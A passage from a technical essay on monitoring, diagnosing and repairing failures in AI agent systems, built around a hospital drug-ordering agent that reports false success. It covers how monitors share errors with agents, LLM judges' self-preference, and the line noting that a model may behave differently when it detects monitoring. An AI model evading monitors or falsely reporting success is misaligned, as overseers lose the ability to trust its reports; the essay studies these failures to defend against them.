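Wu selected incidents that the automatic checks had missed, so the 70% figure does not estimate how often people notice failures first in general. The figure also comes from one system, whose operator classified the incidents with help from Claude, which had helped build the system. The individual cases are still good evidence that a system can pass thousands of tests while producing false output. Many of the longest failures occurred between components, such as between a program's stored version and the one running.

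*Mechanizing the User's Eye*, a follow-up from October 2026, describes an observer that takes over some of the person's work. Once a day, the observer inspects the agent's output rather than the trace of how the agent produced it. Some of its verdicts must quote evidence word for word from the output. The observer may not change anything, a rule adopted after an earlier audit program that applied its own fixes caused three incidents.

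Such an observer could catch a digest that contradicts itself or contains part of an error page. Like other text monitors, it would need the pharmacy's records to catch the false message to the ward. The nurse had evidence besides the message, since the drug wasn't there.

### Epi-Logic's proposal

*Epi-Logic* (Wetzk, 2026), a conceptual paper that reports no experiments, requires such a second source. It proposes a monitor, separate from the agent, that checks whether the assumptions behind the agent's work still hold. Engineers write these assumptions as conditions that a program can test.

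For the hospital, one condition might be that the ordering service still accepts every field name the connecting software sends. A monitor could test this before the first order of the day, without judging any of the model's answers. If the condition failed, the monitor could require human approval for orders or suspend them. But this works only if someone thinks of the condition and the pharmacy publishes its current format.

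Wetzk requires at least one relevant signal that the agent neither produces nor passes on. The reasoning resembles Ferrando's condition for sufficient observations, but it compares two monitors. Let X be the information available to the agent, Z an additional outside signal, and e the lowest error rate that any detector could reach with the information given. Then

e(X, Z) ≤ e(X),

because a detector that has both can always ignore Z. The two sides are equal if Z adds nothing relevant, as when it is a copy of the agent's log. A real detector may also use Z badly and do worse than one without it.

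It is not yet known whether an outside monitor does better in practice. Wetzk proposes comparing a monitor that has outside signals with three alternatives that get the same amount of computation: the same monitor without those signals, the agent's criticism of its own work, and a judge based on the agent's own model. This would separate the benefit of extra evidence from the benefit of running the monitor outside the agent.

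### OmegaGen and the case for inside

Some faults go a long time without any effect that an outside observer can see. A database may answer every query correctly while the task that trims its log files is stuck, so the files grow until the disk is full.

Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, studied 100 partial failures, 20 from each of five widely used systems. In a partial failure, a program keeps running but some of its functions don't work. Some function was stuck in 48% of the cases, and 71% needed particular inputs, conditions or faults elsewhere to trigger them. The median time to diagnose a failure was six days and five hours. Diagnosis was often slow because the symptoms were misleading or the program exposed too little of its internal state.

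They then built OmegaGen, a tool that creates checkers from a program's own code. The ZooKeeper outage shows how it works. The lead server held a lock while saving its data so that other parts of the program couldn't change the data at the same time. A network problem blocked the save, so every request to write new data had to wait for the lock. The heartbeats didn't need the lock and continued.

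1. OmegaGen looks for code that keeps running while the program is in use, such as the loop that saves data.
2. Within that code, it selects operations that are likely to fail in production, such as writing a file, calling another machine or waiting for a lock.
3. It copies these operations into a small checker and leaves out the rest, such as arithmetic.
4. It adds hooks to the main program that pass current data to the checker, so that the checker works with realistic inputs.
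5. The checker runs alongside the main program, in the same process. It reports an error message, an unusually slow operation, or one that takes longer than four seconds.

In the ZooKeeper case, the checker got stuck at the same kind of operation as the main program and raised an alarm after 4.3 seconds. Because the checker was testing one function, the alarm also showed engineers where to look.

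A checker that repeats real operations could do damage, so OmegaGen gives it copies of the data and redirects its file writes to a test file. When Lou and colleagues switched these protections off, the checkers corrupted saved data and crashed programs.

### The test on 22 failures

Lou and colleagues tested OmegaGen on 22 real failures in six large systems. Reproducing each failure took about a week. The systems' built-in heartbeats couldn't detect any of the failures, so the researchers wrote four stronger detectors for comparison. All the detectors ran once a second.

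| Detector | What it checks | Failures detected | What it located |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaGen's checkers | Copies of the program's own operations | 20 of 22 | The faulty instruction or code close to it in 18 cases |
| Logs and metrics | Error messages and health figures | 11 of 22 | The faulty instruction or code close to it in 8 cases |
| Resources | Memory, disk and active threads | 9 of 22 | Only the faulty process |
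| Callers | Replies that clients receive, as in Panorama | 7 of 22 | Usually only the faulty process, and once the wrong one |
| Probes | Artificial requests to internal functions | 3 of 22 | Functions far from the fault |

OmegaGen's median detection time was 4.2 seconds. The four other detectors together found 14 failures.

Panorama's approach found all 15 failures in its own test but only seven in OmegaGen's. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the failures. Panorama's were gray failures, which by definition some user can see, whereas many of OmegaGen's involved internal tasks with no immediate effect on clients. Neither score is an estimate of how many faults the tool would catch in routine use.

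OmegaGen's result also depended partly on preparation. Seven of the 22 failures came from the study that had guided its design, and eight of its 20 detections relied on rules written for a particular system. However, the tool also found 13 of 16 artificial faults in ZooKeeper and a real, previously unreported bug, which the developers confirmed and fixed.

Its checkers slowed the systems by 5.0% to 6.6%. They raised no false alarms in quiet conditions, but up to 1.2% of checks were false alarms under heavy load or during brief errors. For a checker that runs every second, that is up to about 43 false alarms an hour. Repeating or confirming a failed check cut the rate to at most 0.07%, or two to three an hour.

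The log-and-metrics detector caught both failures that OmegaGen missed. In one, the system kept sending new tasks to a machine whose network address it couldn't find. OmegaGen had skipped the relevant code because it didn't seem to do anything risky. The caller-based detector also caught this failure. Together, OmegaGen's checkers and the log-and-metrics detector would therefore have caught all 22 failures, although the log-and-metrics detector also raised false alarms in 3% to 10% of its checks on ZooKeeper.

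Checkers that run inside a program can also crash along with it. *Comprehensive and Efficient Runtime Checking in System Software through Watchdogs* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2019) therefore recommends using outside detectors as well.

### What "inside" means for a language model

OmegaGen's approach suits the ordinary software around a model because much of that software sends requests and waits for replies. Faulty error handling, such as code that silently discards errors, is one of the three most common causes of failure in the study by Lou and colleagues. A checker can catch such an error at the network call, before the faulty code discards it.

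The automatic version would probably still have missed the failed drug order. By default, OmegaGen replaces a checker's network calls with a ping, a short message that tests whether the other machine answers. The ordering service was running, so it would have answered the ping. To detect the rejection, the hospital would need a checker that sends orders to a test interface at the pharmacy, which would check their format without dispensing anything.

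Checking the model itself is harder. An ordinary program often produces an error signal when an operation fails, but a model produces a false sentence by the same kind of calculation as a true one. Lou and colleagues say that OmegaGen is ineffective against such silent errors, where the program runs normally but gives a wrong result. Silent errors made up 15% of the failures in their study of ordinary software.

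For a model, an "inside" check can use its activations, its reasoning text or its answers to questions about its own work.

Activations are the hardest of these for the model to misdescribe, because a separate program reads them directly. But the probes described earlier cannot detect a rejection that never reached the model.

Reasoning text is more useful for diagnosis than for detection. Suppose the hospital already knows that the pharmacy rejected an order and that the error message reached the model. If the reasoning text mentions the error and then includes a plan to report success, the investigator has a good lead. If it doesn't mention the error, the investigator learns less, because the model may have overlooked the error or left it out of the text. The text is part of the model's output, so an investigator needs other evidence before treating it as a record of why the model acted.

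A model's report on its own work is the weakest evidence in the pharmacy case. Like a heartbeat signal, a fluent reply proves that the model is running but not that the order exists. Wu argues that the models in the four fail-plausible cases behaved as expected given their training, and that the surrounding system had given them polluted text. Wu proposes keeping error logs out of the model's input and labeling the source of each piece of information.

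Asking the model the same question several times would not make its report much more reliable. If a misleading reply makes the model report success in 99 runs out of 100, five independent runs will all give the false answer about 95% of the time. Their agreement shows that the answer is stable, but it is easy to mistake for evidence that the answer is true.

A model may also behave differently when it can detect monitoring, so checks that it cannot detect or influence have an advantage.

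Self-checks are still useful when the model has the information it needs. A model given the patient's weight and the dosing rules may detect its own arithmetic mistake on a second reading, before the order leaves the ward's system and as early as any outside observer could. The hospital should treat a reported mistake as a reason to stop and investigate, and a report of no mistakes as weak evidence that the order is correct.

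### Where to place a diagnoser

The table compares five placements. The delays are typical for the pharmacy case and would differ in other systems.

| Placement | Access | Independence from the agent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | Activations, reasoning text and self-checks, but only information the model received | Low, although a separate program can read the activations | Almost none for a probe, seconds for a self-check |
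| In the process | Original replies, internal data and the exact operation that failed | Partial, since a crash or hostile code can affect both | Milliseconds for a hook, seconds for a regular check |
| Beside it, as a separate process or gateway | Traffic and records that reach it | Protected from most crashes, but the same operator controls both | Milliseconds to seconds |
| At the receiving service | Whether a request arrived and what the service did with it | High, although the service has faults of its own | Immediate for a rejected order, but a lost order needs a deadline or a complaint |
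| In another organisation, such as an auditor | Only what the hospital and pharmacy share | Highest, unless its only source is the agent's log | Usually hours or longer |

Diagnosis that runs lower in the table generally has less access to the monitored system but is more independent of it. No single location is enough to explain the missing order quickly and reliably. The pharmacy knows that it rejected a request but not what the model received. The agent's process contains the faulty code, but it may also misreport what happened.

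Tools for ordinary storage systems have dealt with this by observing the system from more than one place. *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (2019) describes Kaleidoscope, which detects failures from the clients' side and looks for their causes on the servers. Comparing many clients also narrows the search, because a faulty component often affects several of them.

### Sensors inside, judgement outside

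The hospital could divide the work similarly. Small sensors inside the agent's software would collect detailed evidence, and a diagnoser on another machine would interpret it. The sensors could stay simple, and engineers could change the diagnostic rules without altering the agent, which was the clearest benefit in the Rainbow trial.

For each drug order, the design would work as follows.

1. A hook in the connecting software copies the ordering service's reply as soon as it arrives, before any code interprets it.
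2. Another hook copies the text that the model receives.
3. Both hooks send their copies to a store that the agent cannot edit and that reveals later changes.
4. A gateway, or the pharmacy itself, sends its own record of the reply to the same store.
5. The diagnoser compares the three records and looks for the first place where they differ.

For the failed order, the gateway and the first hook would both show a rejection, but the model's text would show no error. The fault must then be in the code between the two hooks, so an engineer would need to read only a small part of the connecting software.

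The gateway's record is necessary even though the hook provides the same information, because hostile code could alter the data from both hooks so that their copies agree but are false. Wetzk requires one signal that the agent neither produces nor passes on, which rules out putting every sensor inside the monitored system. When the gateway shows a rejection and the first hook shows an acceptance, the diagnoser should suspect the hook or the software around it before the model.

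The diagnoser can still misinterpret good evidence, especially if it uses a model that makes the same mistakes as the agent's. Plain code can compare these three records, so the hospital could use a language model only when the records agree but the order is still wrong.

Sensors and checks need testing too. Wu found that 67 automatic checks had been running empty commands for months, and that a text-processing error had stopped a monitoring script for seven days. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to see whether each check raises an alarm. The hospital could do the same by making the test entrance reject an order and confirming that the outside diagnoser identifies the right part.

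Some responses should stay inside the monitored system because they can't wait for a second machine. If the network drops a request before it leaves the hospital, the connecting software can resend it immediately. If the pharmacy rejects an order, the same software should pass the error to the model right away. In both cases it should also report what happened, because the diagnoser can't later explain an error that the software handled without reporting.

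## How much an independent diagnoser adds

A diagnoser built by another team and run on another machine can still miss the same faults as the agent. Its value depends on how often it is right when the agent is wrong, which cannot be calculated from the diagnoser's overall error rate alone.

### The probability that both miss a fault

Suppose the agent fails to notice a rejected order with probability p₁, and a monitor misses it with probability p₂. The probability that both miss it is

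p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation ρ is 0 if the two sets of misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation ρ | Both miss the fault | Share of the agent's misses that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.028 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0% |

The monitor misses 10% of all rejected orders in every row, so an engineer who tested only the monitor would get the same score each time.

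Correlation between the two sides' misses raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when misses are rare. If each side misses one fault in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both sides will miss about one fault in a million. With a correlation of only 0.1, both will miss about one in 10,000.

The two sides don't have to influence each other for this to happen. Suppose 20% of rejected orders are hard to notice, and each side misses 42% of these but only 2% of the rest. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their mistakes on any particular order are independent, they both miss

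0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02² ≈ 3.6%

of rejected orders, instead of 1%, because the hard cases are hard for both.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, every version processes the same input, and the majority answer is used. Engineers once hoped that versions written separately would fail independently, and many calculations of the method's benefit assumed that they did. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

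Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

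The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would imply if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from California failed in all 323 of those cases, though less than one shared failure would be expected if their failures were independent.

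Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, the testing inadequate and the development process casual. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

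In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a vote fails when programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. They had found programs that failed together because of seemingly unrelated mistakes. The study of six programs had published no test of whether failures were independent. They added that the study's detailed specification had left the programmers little room to write different programs.

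A group led by NASA then tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that such programs fail independently. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that the success of duplicated hardware doesn't automatically carry over to software, because hardware parts wear out independently while software fails from design faults.

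The critics were right that student programs are weak evidence about industrial ones, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. But the critics had no controlled experiment showing that a stricter process makes failures independent.

Voting still helped, as groups of three programs failed in about 0.004% of cases, roughly 17 times less often than single programs. The usual calculation, which assumes that programs fail independently, would have predicted about 0.0001%, understating the failure rate more than thirtyfold.

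The assumption is even harder to check for software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify it at such low failure rates.

The cost of writing several versions used to limit N-version programming mainly to safety-critical systems. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again. Whether these versions fail together will depend partly on how similar the models' mistakes are.

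### Correlated errors among language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
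| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Accurate models shared more errors than weak ones, even when the models came from different companies. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on Helm, and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer over 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. Buying the monitor from another vendor may therefore help less than a hospital would expect.

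These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong and don't show how often that happens, so they are not values of ρ. The comparison with random choice also assumes that all wrong answers are equally plausible. If one wrong option looks especially plausible, two models could both choose it without having anything else in common.

The agreement rate matters for a monitor that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's, because the monitor accepts a wrong answer whenever both make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models for this reason, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture.

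### Judges that favour their own work

Using one model as both agent and monitor can also bias the monitor's judgments. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) examines a related effect closer to monitoring, in which a model judges the same action differently depending on whether the action appears to be its own. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer, where a monitor's leniency does the most damage. An operator who has to use the same model for both roles should at least show the monitor the agent's actions in a new conversation, as someone else's work.

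Models may favor their own text because they find it predictable, and they tend to give predictable text higher scores. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing outputs that a judge found similarly predictable. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, self-preference was 1.48 on a coding test and 1.03 on a health test, where 1 means no self-preference. Predictability therefore doesn't fully explain the bias in coding, though very little bias remained on the health test.

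*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) cautions that a judge may choose its own wrong answer only because the question is too hard for it. As a baseline, the paper proposes measuring how often the judge chooses an equally capable model's wrong answer to the same question, and counting only the excess over this rate as self-preference. This matters because replacing the judge with a different model would remove self-preference but wouldn't help if the question is too hard for both models.

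Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either, if they have the same biases. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. A panel of model judges could therefore agree with an agent's account of its work and still be wrong.

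### What a model and its monitor can share

Shared training is only one source of common mistakes.

| What they share | How both could fail on a drug order | A way to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned to read "order received" as "order accepted" | Let ordinary code check the order's status |
| Vendor | One update makes both models worse | Use another vendor, or update the two at different times |
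| Prompts | An engineer copies a wrong dosing rule into both | Have a pharmacist write the monitor's rules separately |
| Inputs | Both read the false "status: ok" | Give the monitor the pharmacy's record |
| Infrastructure | Both use the connecting software that discards errors | Give the monitor its own connection |

The last two rows matter most in the pharmacy case, because a different model wouldn't help a monitor that reads only the agent's log.

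The hospital can estimate the correlation for its own system by deliberately causing faults in a test environment. Suppose it causes 200 faults, and the agent and the monitor each miss 20. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about two of the same faults. If they both miss 11, the joint miss rate is 0.055 and ρ is 0.5. The engineers should then examine those 11 cases to find out what the agent and the monitor have in common. The estimate covers only the kinds of fault the engineers thought of causing.

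### A complex channel paired with a simple one

Measuring correlation is difficult when failures are rare. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to avoid measuring it for one type of design. A complex channel, A, performs most of the system's functions and will sometimes fail. A second channel, B, is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never have a critical failure however long it runs. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state.

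The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of code. The other is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers could plausibly argue that its design contains no faults.

Let p_A be the probability that A fails when the system needs it, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect.

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
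2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this occasion. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

The probability that the system fails is then at most p_A × p_B.

The product is valid because p_B is the probability that B contains any critical fault at all, not a failure rate. If p_B is 1%, there is a 1% chance that B has such a fault, which doesn't mean that B misses 1% of A's failures. For two channels that both sometimes fail, Littlewood and Rushby add a covariance to the product of the failure rates. The second term in the correlation formula plays the same role.

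In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and a misunderstanding of the requirements could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes common to both. If P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates without such causes, the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

They consider C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻² plausible for a well-designed system, which gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Half of this comes from common causes. Reducing P_B to 10⁻⁴ through further checking would lower the bound only to about 1 × 10⁻⁵, so after that the engineers should work on the common causes.

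Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to a working system with a monitor that can only raise an alarm, so something else must respond. The common causes of failure include any sensors or other mechanisms that the system and the monitor share.

### Why simple rules have the advantage

The hospital's rule that a pharmacy receipt must arrive within 60 seconds is a good candidate for channel B. The rule has few states, so engineers could exhaustively test the program that implements it or prove that the program follows it. The claim of perfection would also have to cover the code that collects and matches the receipts.

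A learned monitor can rarely support the claim that it might be perfect. Even the best text monitor that Guan, Chen and Pan tested missed some harmful responses. A monitor with known misses is certainly imperfect, so p_B = 1 and the bound is p_A, the failure rate without any monitor. The learned monitor may still catch many failures, but an operator has to measure how its misses overlap with the agent's failures. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, likewise restrict the product bound to cases where the second channel is simple enough that it might be perfect.

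The rule is simple, so it covers very little. A learned monitor is still useful for judging free text, as long as nobody multiplies its error rate by the agent's to estimate how often both fail.

A perfect monitor can also enforce the wrong rule. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines flight in 1997 on which a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, and the instrument displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover.

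In another of their cases, an independent measurement was correct but had no effect. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped in 2005 because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The active fuel computer was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel level and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that warning unless both fuel computers had failed. The hospital would have the same problem if it suppressed the receipt alarm whenever the agent reported that it was healthy.

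### How many units it takes to find the faulty one

Even if a monitor fails independently of the agent, a disagreement between them doesn't show which is wrong. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, which became a journal article in 1967, worked out when units that test each other can identify the faulty ones. In their model, a sound unit always gives a correct verdict on the unit it tests, but a faulty unit may give either verdict. To identify up to t faulty units from a single round of tests, a system of n units needs

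n ≥ 2t + 1.

A set of 2t units isn't enough, because the units could form two equal groups in which every unit passes the members of its own group and fails those of the other. The results would be the same whichever group was faulty. With 2t + 1 units, at least t + 1 are sound. If every unit tests every other, these sound units all pass each other, and a group that large can't consist entirely of faulty units.

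Take two units, an agent and a monitor, at most one of which is faulty. These are the possible results:

| Faulty unit | Agent's verdict on the monitor | Monitor's verdict on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Sound | Sound |
| Agent | Sound or faulty | Faulty |
| Monitor | Faulty | Sound or faulty |

If each finds the other faulty, the result fits both of the last two rows, and repeating the tests may not help.

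With the pharmacy's record system added as a third unit, the agent tests the monitor, the monitor tests the record system, and the record system tests the agent.

| Faulty unit | Agent on monitor | Monitor on pharmacy | Pharmacy on agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sound | Sound | Sound |
| Agent | Sound or faulty | Sound | Faulty |
| Monitor | Faulty | Sound or faulty | Sound |
| Pharmacy | Sound | Faulty | Sound or faulty |

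No set of results fits more than one row, so three tests identify any single faulty unit. Identifying two faulty units would take at least five units, each tested by at least two others.

### A third source for the missing order

The hospital can run a similar test by comparing records. If the agent's log shows an order and the monitor finds none, the agent may have reported a false success, or the monitor may have lost a receipt. The pharmacy's order list can show which happened.

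The model of Preparata and colleagues assumes that a fault-free unit's tests never miss a fault, whereas tests of a language model often do. It also assumes a limit on how many units are faulty at once, and a common cause can break that limit. For example, if the monitor reads only the agent's log, the monitor and the agent would both report an order that isn't on the pharmacy's list, and a majority vote would reach the wrong conclusion by two to one.

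The hospital should therefore find out where each source got its information before it counts how many sources agree. A log and a monitor that only reads the log count as one source. The pharmacy's list should also get more weight than the others on this question, because the pharmacy dispenses drugs from it.

The list can mislead too, for instance if someone searches for the order under the wrong patient number. If the list shows no order but the monitor holds a receipt signed by the pharmacy, a pharmacist should look into the contradiction before anyone enters the order again.

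## Automatic repair and its risks

A pharmacist who re-enters an apparently missing order is making a repair, which would be dangerous if the first order did exist. A wrong diagnosis does little harm until a person or program acts on it, and a program can do so within seconds and repeatedly.

### Repair actions

Operators of AI agents can choose from roughly the following repairs.

| Repair | Faults it can fix | Can the operator undo it? | Evidence it can destroy |
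|---|---|---|---|
| Retry the operation | Brief faults, such as a congested network | No, if the first attempt had worked and the retry duplicates it | The first error message, if the retry overwrites it |
| Restart the program | Stuck operations, full queues, damaged working state | No, the working state is lost | The program's memory and any log events it hasn't sent |
| Clear the agent's memory | False or planted information that the agent stored | Only from a copy | The stored text that misled the model |
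| Roll back the model, prompt or tool | Faults that came with a recent update | Usually, by installing the newer version again | Little, if the operator keeps the faulty version |
| Switch to a simpler fallback | Faults in the agent that the fallback doesn't share | Yes, but someone has to transfer the work done meanwhile | Little, but no new examples of the fault appear |
| Isolate the agent from tools or networks | None, but it stops the harm from spreading | Yes | Open connections and unfinished exchanges |
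| Hand over to a person | Faults that nobody foresaw | Yes, but perhaps not what the person does | The original entries, if the person corrects them without keeping a copy |

A restart is the easiest of these repairs to automate, but it can erase evidence of what went wrong. The software can limit this loss by saving a copy of its state first, although a badly damaged program may be unable to do so.

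A retry is safe only if repeating the request does no harm. The ordering service can ensure this by requiring a unique number with each order and ignoring any order whose number it has already processed. A rollback leaves behind whatever the faulty version wrote, such as false notes in the agent's memory, so the operator may have to clear those too.

### A repair for the missing order

Suppose the 60-second alarm has sounded and the diagnoser has traced the failure to the connecting software. The hospital could proceed as follows.

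1. Stop the agent from placing orders and have the ward phone them in.
2. Compare the agent's log with the pharmacy's list to find every missing order since the renaming. A pharmacist enters each one after checking that the patient still needs it.
3. Correct the field name in the connecting software, and make the software pass error messages to the model.
4. Send two orders to the pharmacy's test interface, one that the service should accept and one that it should reject. Check that the agent reports both correctly.
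5. Let the agent order for one ward, then for the others if the receipts arrive.

A program could take the first step automatically, because staff can easily reverse it and have another way to order drugs. The third step changes code that every later order depends on, so an engineer should review it.

Restarting the agent would fix neither fault, because the connecting software would run the same code. If a repair program checked the agent's log to see whether the restart had worked, it would find a new "status: ok" after the next order and close the incident. The restart might also erase the reply that reached the model, which the diagnoser needs as evidence.

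Rolling back the connecting software would not help either, because its earlier versions also use `drug_code`. The change that caused the rejections happened at the pharmacy, and a rollback can undo only changes to parts that the operator controls.

### The Simplex design

Simplex is a design for switching to a simpler fallback before harm occurs. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe four parts that act on the machine under control:

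- a primary controller, which performs well but may be too complex to verify
- a backup controller, which can keep the machine safe
- a monitor, which checks whether the machine is approaching a safety limit
- decision logic, which selects the controller whose command takes effect.

Such methods are part of run-time assurance, which corrects unsafe commands while a machine operates. The primary controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

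The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car driving towards a wall. If the car is at distance d, has speed v and can brake at a rate a, it can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2ad.

A car that is 50 metres from a wall and can brake at 8 metres per second squared can stop in time only if its speed is at most about 28 metres per second. At 30 metres per second, no controller can prevent the crash, so a monitor that detects only contact with the wall would raise the alarm too late.

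Simplex therefore repeats these steps many times a second.

1. Predict the state to which the primary controller's next command would lead.
2. Check whether the backup could keep the machine safe from that state onwards.
3. If it could, carry out the command. Otherwise, use the backup's command.

If the machine starts in a state from which the backup is safe, either choice in the last step keeps it in such a state. The proof requires an accurate prediction and a working backup, but no knowledge of the primary controller, which could be a neural network or a careless pilot. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the backup and the decision module must both run correctly in every control cycle, because the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

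*Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, where a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits. ASTM has published a standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft.

Engineers do not always have to verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this verification with checks during operation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that such a system can check each escape route an untrusted backup generates and keep the latest safe one in reserve. If the next route fails the check, the machine follows the reserve route. These checks work because a program can calculate where an aircraft will go.

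### Preventing harm from the safety system

The developers of the F-16 system ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt it or switch it off.

There were practical reasons for this order. With faulty navigation data, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them without protection. The developers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From these tests they set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, so that the system would normally act only after an alert pilot would have pulled up.

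### Why language tasks often lack a fallback

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still relies on the Simplex design for physical machines with learned components. The design is harder to apply to language agents, and *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats diagnosing and controlling their failures with such methods as an open question.

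One obstacle is setting the safety limit, because there is no agreed measure of how close a conversation is to becoming harmful, as there is for distance to the ground. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that instructions such as "be empathetic" are hard to turn into tests a program can run. Harm can also build up over many replies that each seem acceptable. Their framework uses a second model to check and redirect the first, but they do not claim an absolute guarantee for it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that the possible failures of language agents are open-ended, so developers cannot list them all.

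The other obstacle is that the backup action can itself do harm. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a "safe halt", in which the agent takes no action, gives a short explanation and passes the task to a person. This is a reasonable default for a payment or a change to a database, but a patient may need a drug within the hour, and the person who takes over may be asleep or busy. A standard reply can also do harm. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a clinic's calming system that makes a distressed visitor feel worse by offering generic advice.

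A language agent can still have a good fallback for narrow tasks. The ward can order drugs by phone or through a fixed form, and a program can check the form's fields. But Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller could meet the requirements alone, so if the form can do everything the hospital wants, the hospital should use it instead of the agent. An agent is most useful for requests that don't fit a form, and the form can't serve as a fallback for those.

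Designers can also restrict what the agent may change. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) requires an agent's proposed changes to cloud infrastructure to pass through a gate. The gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change makes sense is probabilistic. The gate can therefore guarantee that the required checks took place, but not that their results were correct.

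### AOI: separate permissions for diagnosis and repair

Yang, Chen and colleagues built a system of language-model agents that diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud software (*AOI*, 2026). No single agent can both plan and carry out a repair.

1. The Observer forms a hypothesis and decides what to do next. It cannot run commands.
2. If the Observer needs more evidence, the Probe runs commands that only read, such as listing programs or fetching their logs.
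3. The Compressor removes repeated lines and summarises the results, because the raw output would be too long for the Observer.
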